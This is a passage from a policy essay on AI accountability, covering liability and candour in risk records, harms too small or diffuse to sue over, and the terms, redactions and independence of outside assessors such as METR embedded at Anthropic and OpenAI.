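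The objection about candour is harder to answer. A sentence such as "this model may cause as many as 4.6 evictions a year" would sound terrible in court, so a cautious official would never write it, and a lawyer would advise the department to delete it. The FTC's demands give AI companies the same reason to keep their incident reports short, since more thorough records mean more to hand over.

Other fields have dealt with this by protecting some records but not others. In US aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. US federal courts don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, so that nobody puts off a repair for fear of a lawsuit. The city could promise not to discipline caseworkers for near misses they report. It shouldn't extend any protection to the flag logs or the payment dates,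 because an injured family has no case without them.

The law can also give departments a reason to record risks candidly. If a department had a duty to assess a risk and has no record of doing so, a court could presume that it didn't, and leave the department to prove otherwise. This would not be enough on its own. Palmen's memo was candid, but it helped nobody for three years because no one outside the government could read it.

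### Harms nobody sues over, and systems nobody needed

Suppose each wrongly delayed payment costs a family €60 in overdraft charges. With 1,140 wrong flags a year, the total is €68,400, but no family will sue over €60. This is one reason to combine liability with regulation. A collective lawsuit or an ombudsman can also help if someone can identify the families.

Some harms have no particular victim who could sue. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) is concerned that AI-generated content harms public debate, for example by weakening trust in the institutions that separate reliable information from rubbish. He argues that risk regulation also misses this harm, because laws such as the AI Act concentrate on risks that regulators can measure. His remedies include more competition between platforms and legal duties of loyalty to users. Unlike impact assessments, these would change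 what companies earn money from.

The law professor Margot Kaminski has a more basic objection, which *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) summarises. She argues that regulating risk in advance assumes people will adopt the technology whatever harm it does, and can obscure harms that are hard to quantify, including those to marginalised groups. The paper's analysis of reports from 18 US state committees on AI gives this some support. It found that the committees emphasised benefits over risks and discussed the risks only cursorily.

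The usual reply to Kaminski's objection is that an assessment can end in a refusal. The Council of Europe's method asks at the start whether anyone needs the system, and Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check. But Amsterdam stopped only after a pilot on real applicants, and by then a city has committed staff, money and its reputation to going ahead. The reply answers most of the objection only if the city council can reject a system before anyone signs a contract. One way to check whether assessments lead to refusals is to count the proposals they have stopped in a given city.

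### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An organisation's records are of limited use if only the organisation can read them. Two leading AI companies have recently given outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

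*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, details of model architecture and confidential communications with lawyers. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The category covering communications with lawyers needs watching, because a company may be able to prevent publication of its incident reports by routing them through its legal department.

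The first results came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

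METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so it may have started under different terms. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

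METR published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If those models ever cause serious harm, it will matter a great deal who thought they had crossed the threshold and when, and the review is a dated public record from outside Anthropic.

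Before these reports appeared, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not a meaningful check. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Money looks like less of a problem, because METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

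The criticism about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, says that METR had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. METR can report its findings to a forum, but another body has to serve as that forum.

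OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors makes it less likely that all will miss the same problem, but an assessor who notices a problem just outside the agreed scope may have no right to follow it up. Delay can matter as much as redaction, because a warning that appears after a model's release comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use it.

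Companies have secrets worth protecting, and some details of dangerous capabilities shouldn't be public. These are good reasons to redact a report for the public, but not for a regulator. If a public authority received the full report and everyone else the redacted one, the authority could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion, and act if it doesn't. The city can do the same on a small scale through its contract, which should let the auditor choose what to examine and send the complete findings to the council in confidence, with the supplier's trade secrets removed only from the published copy.
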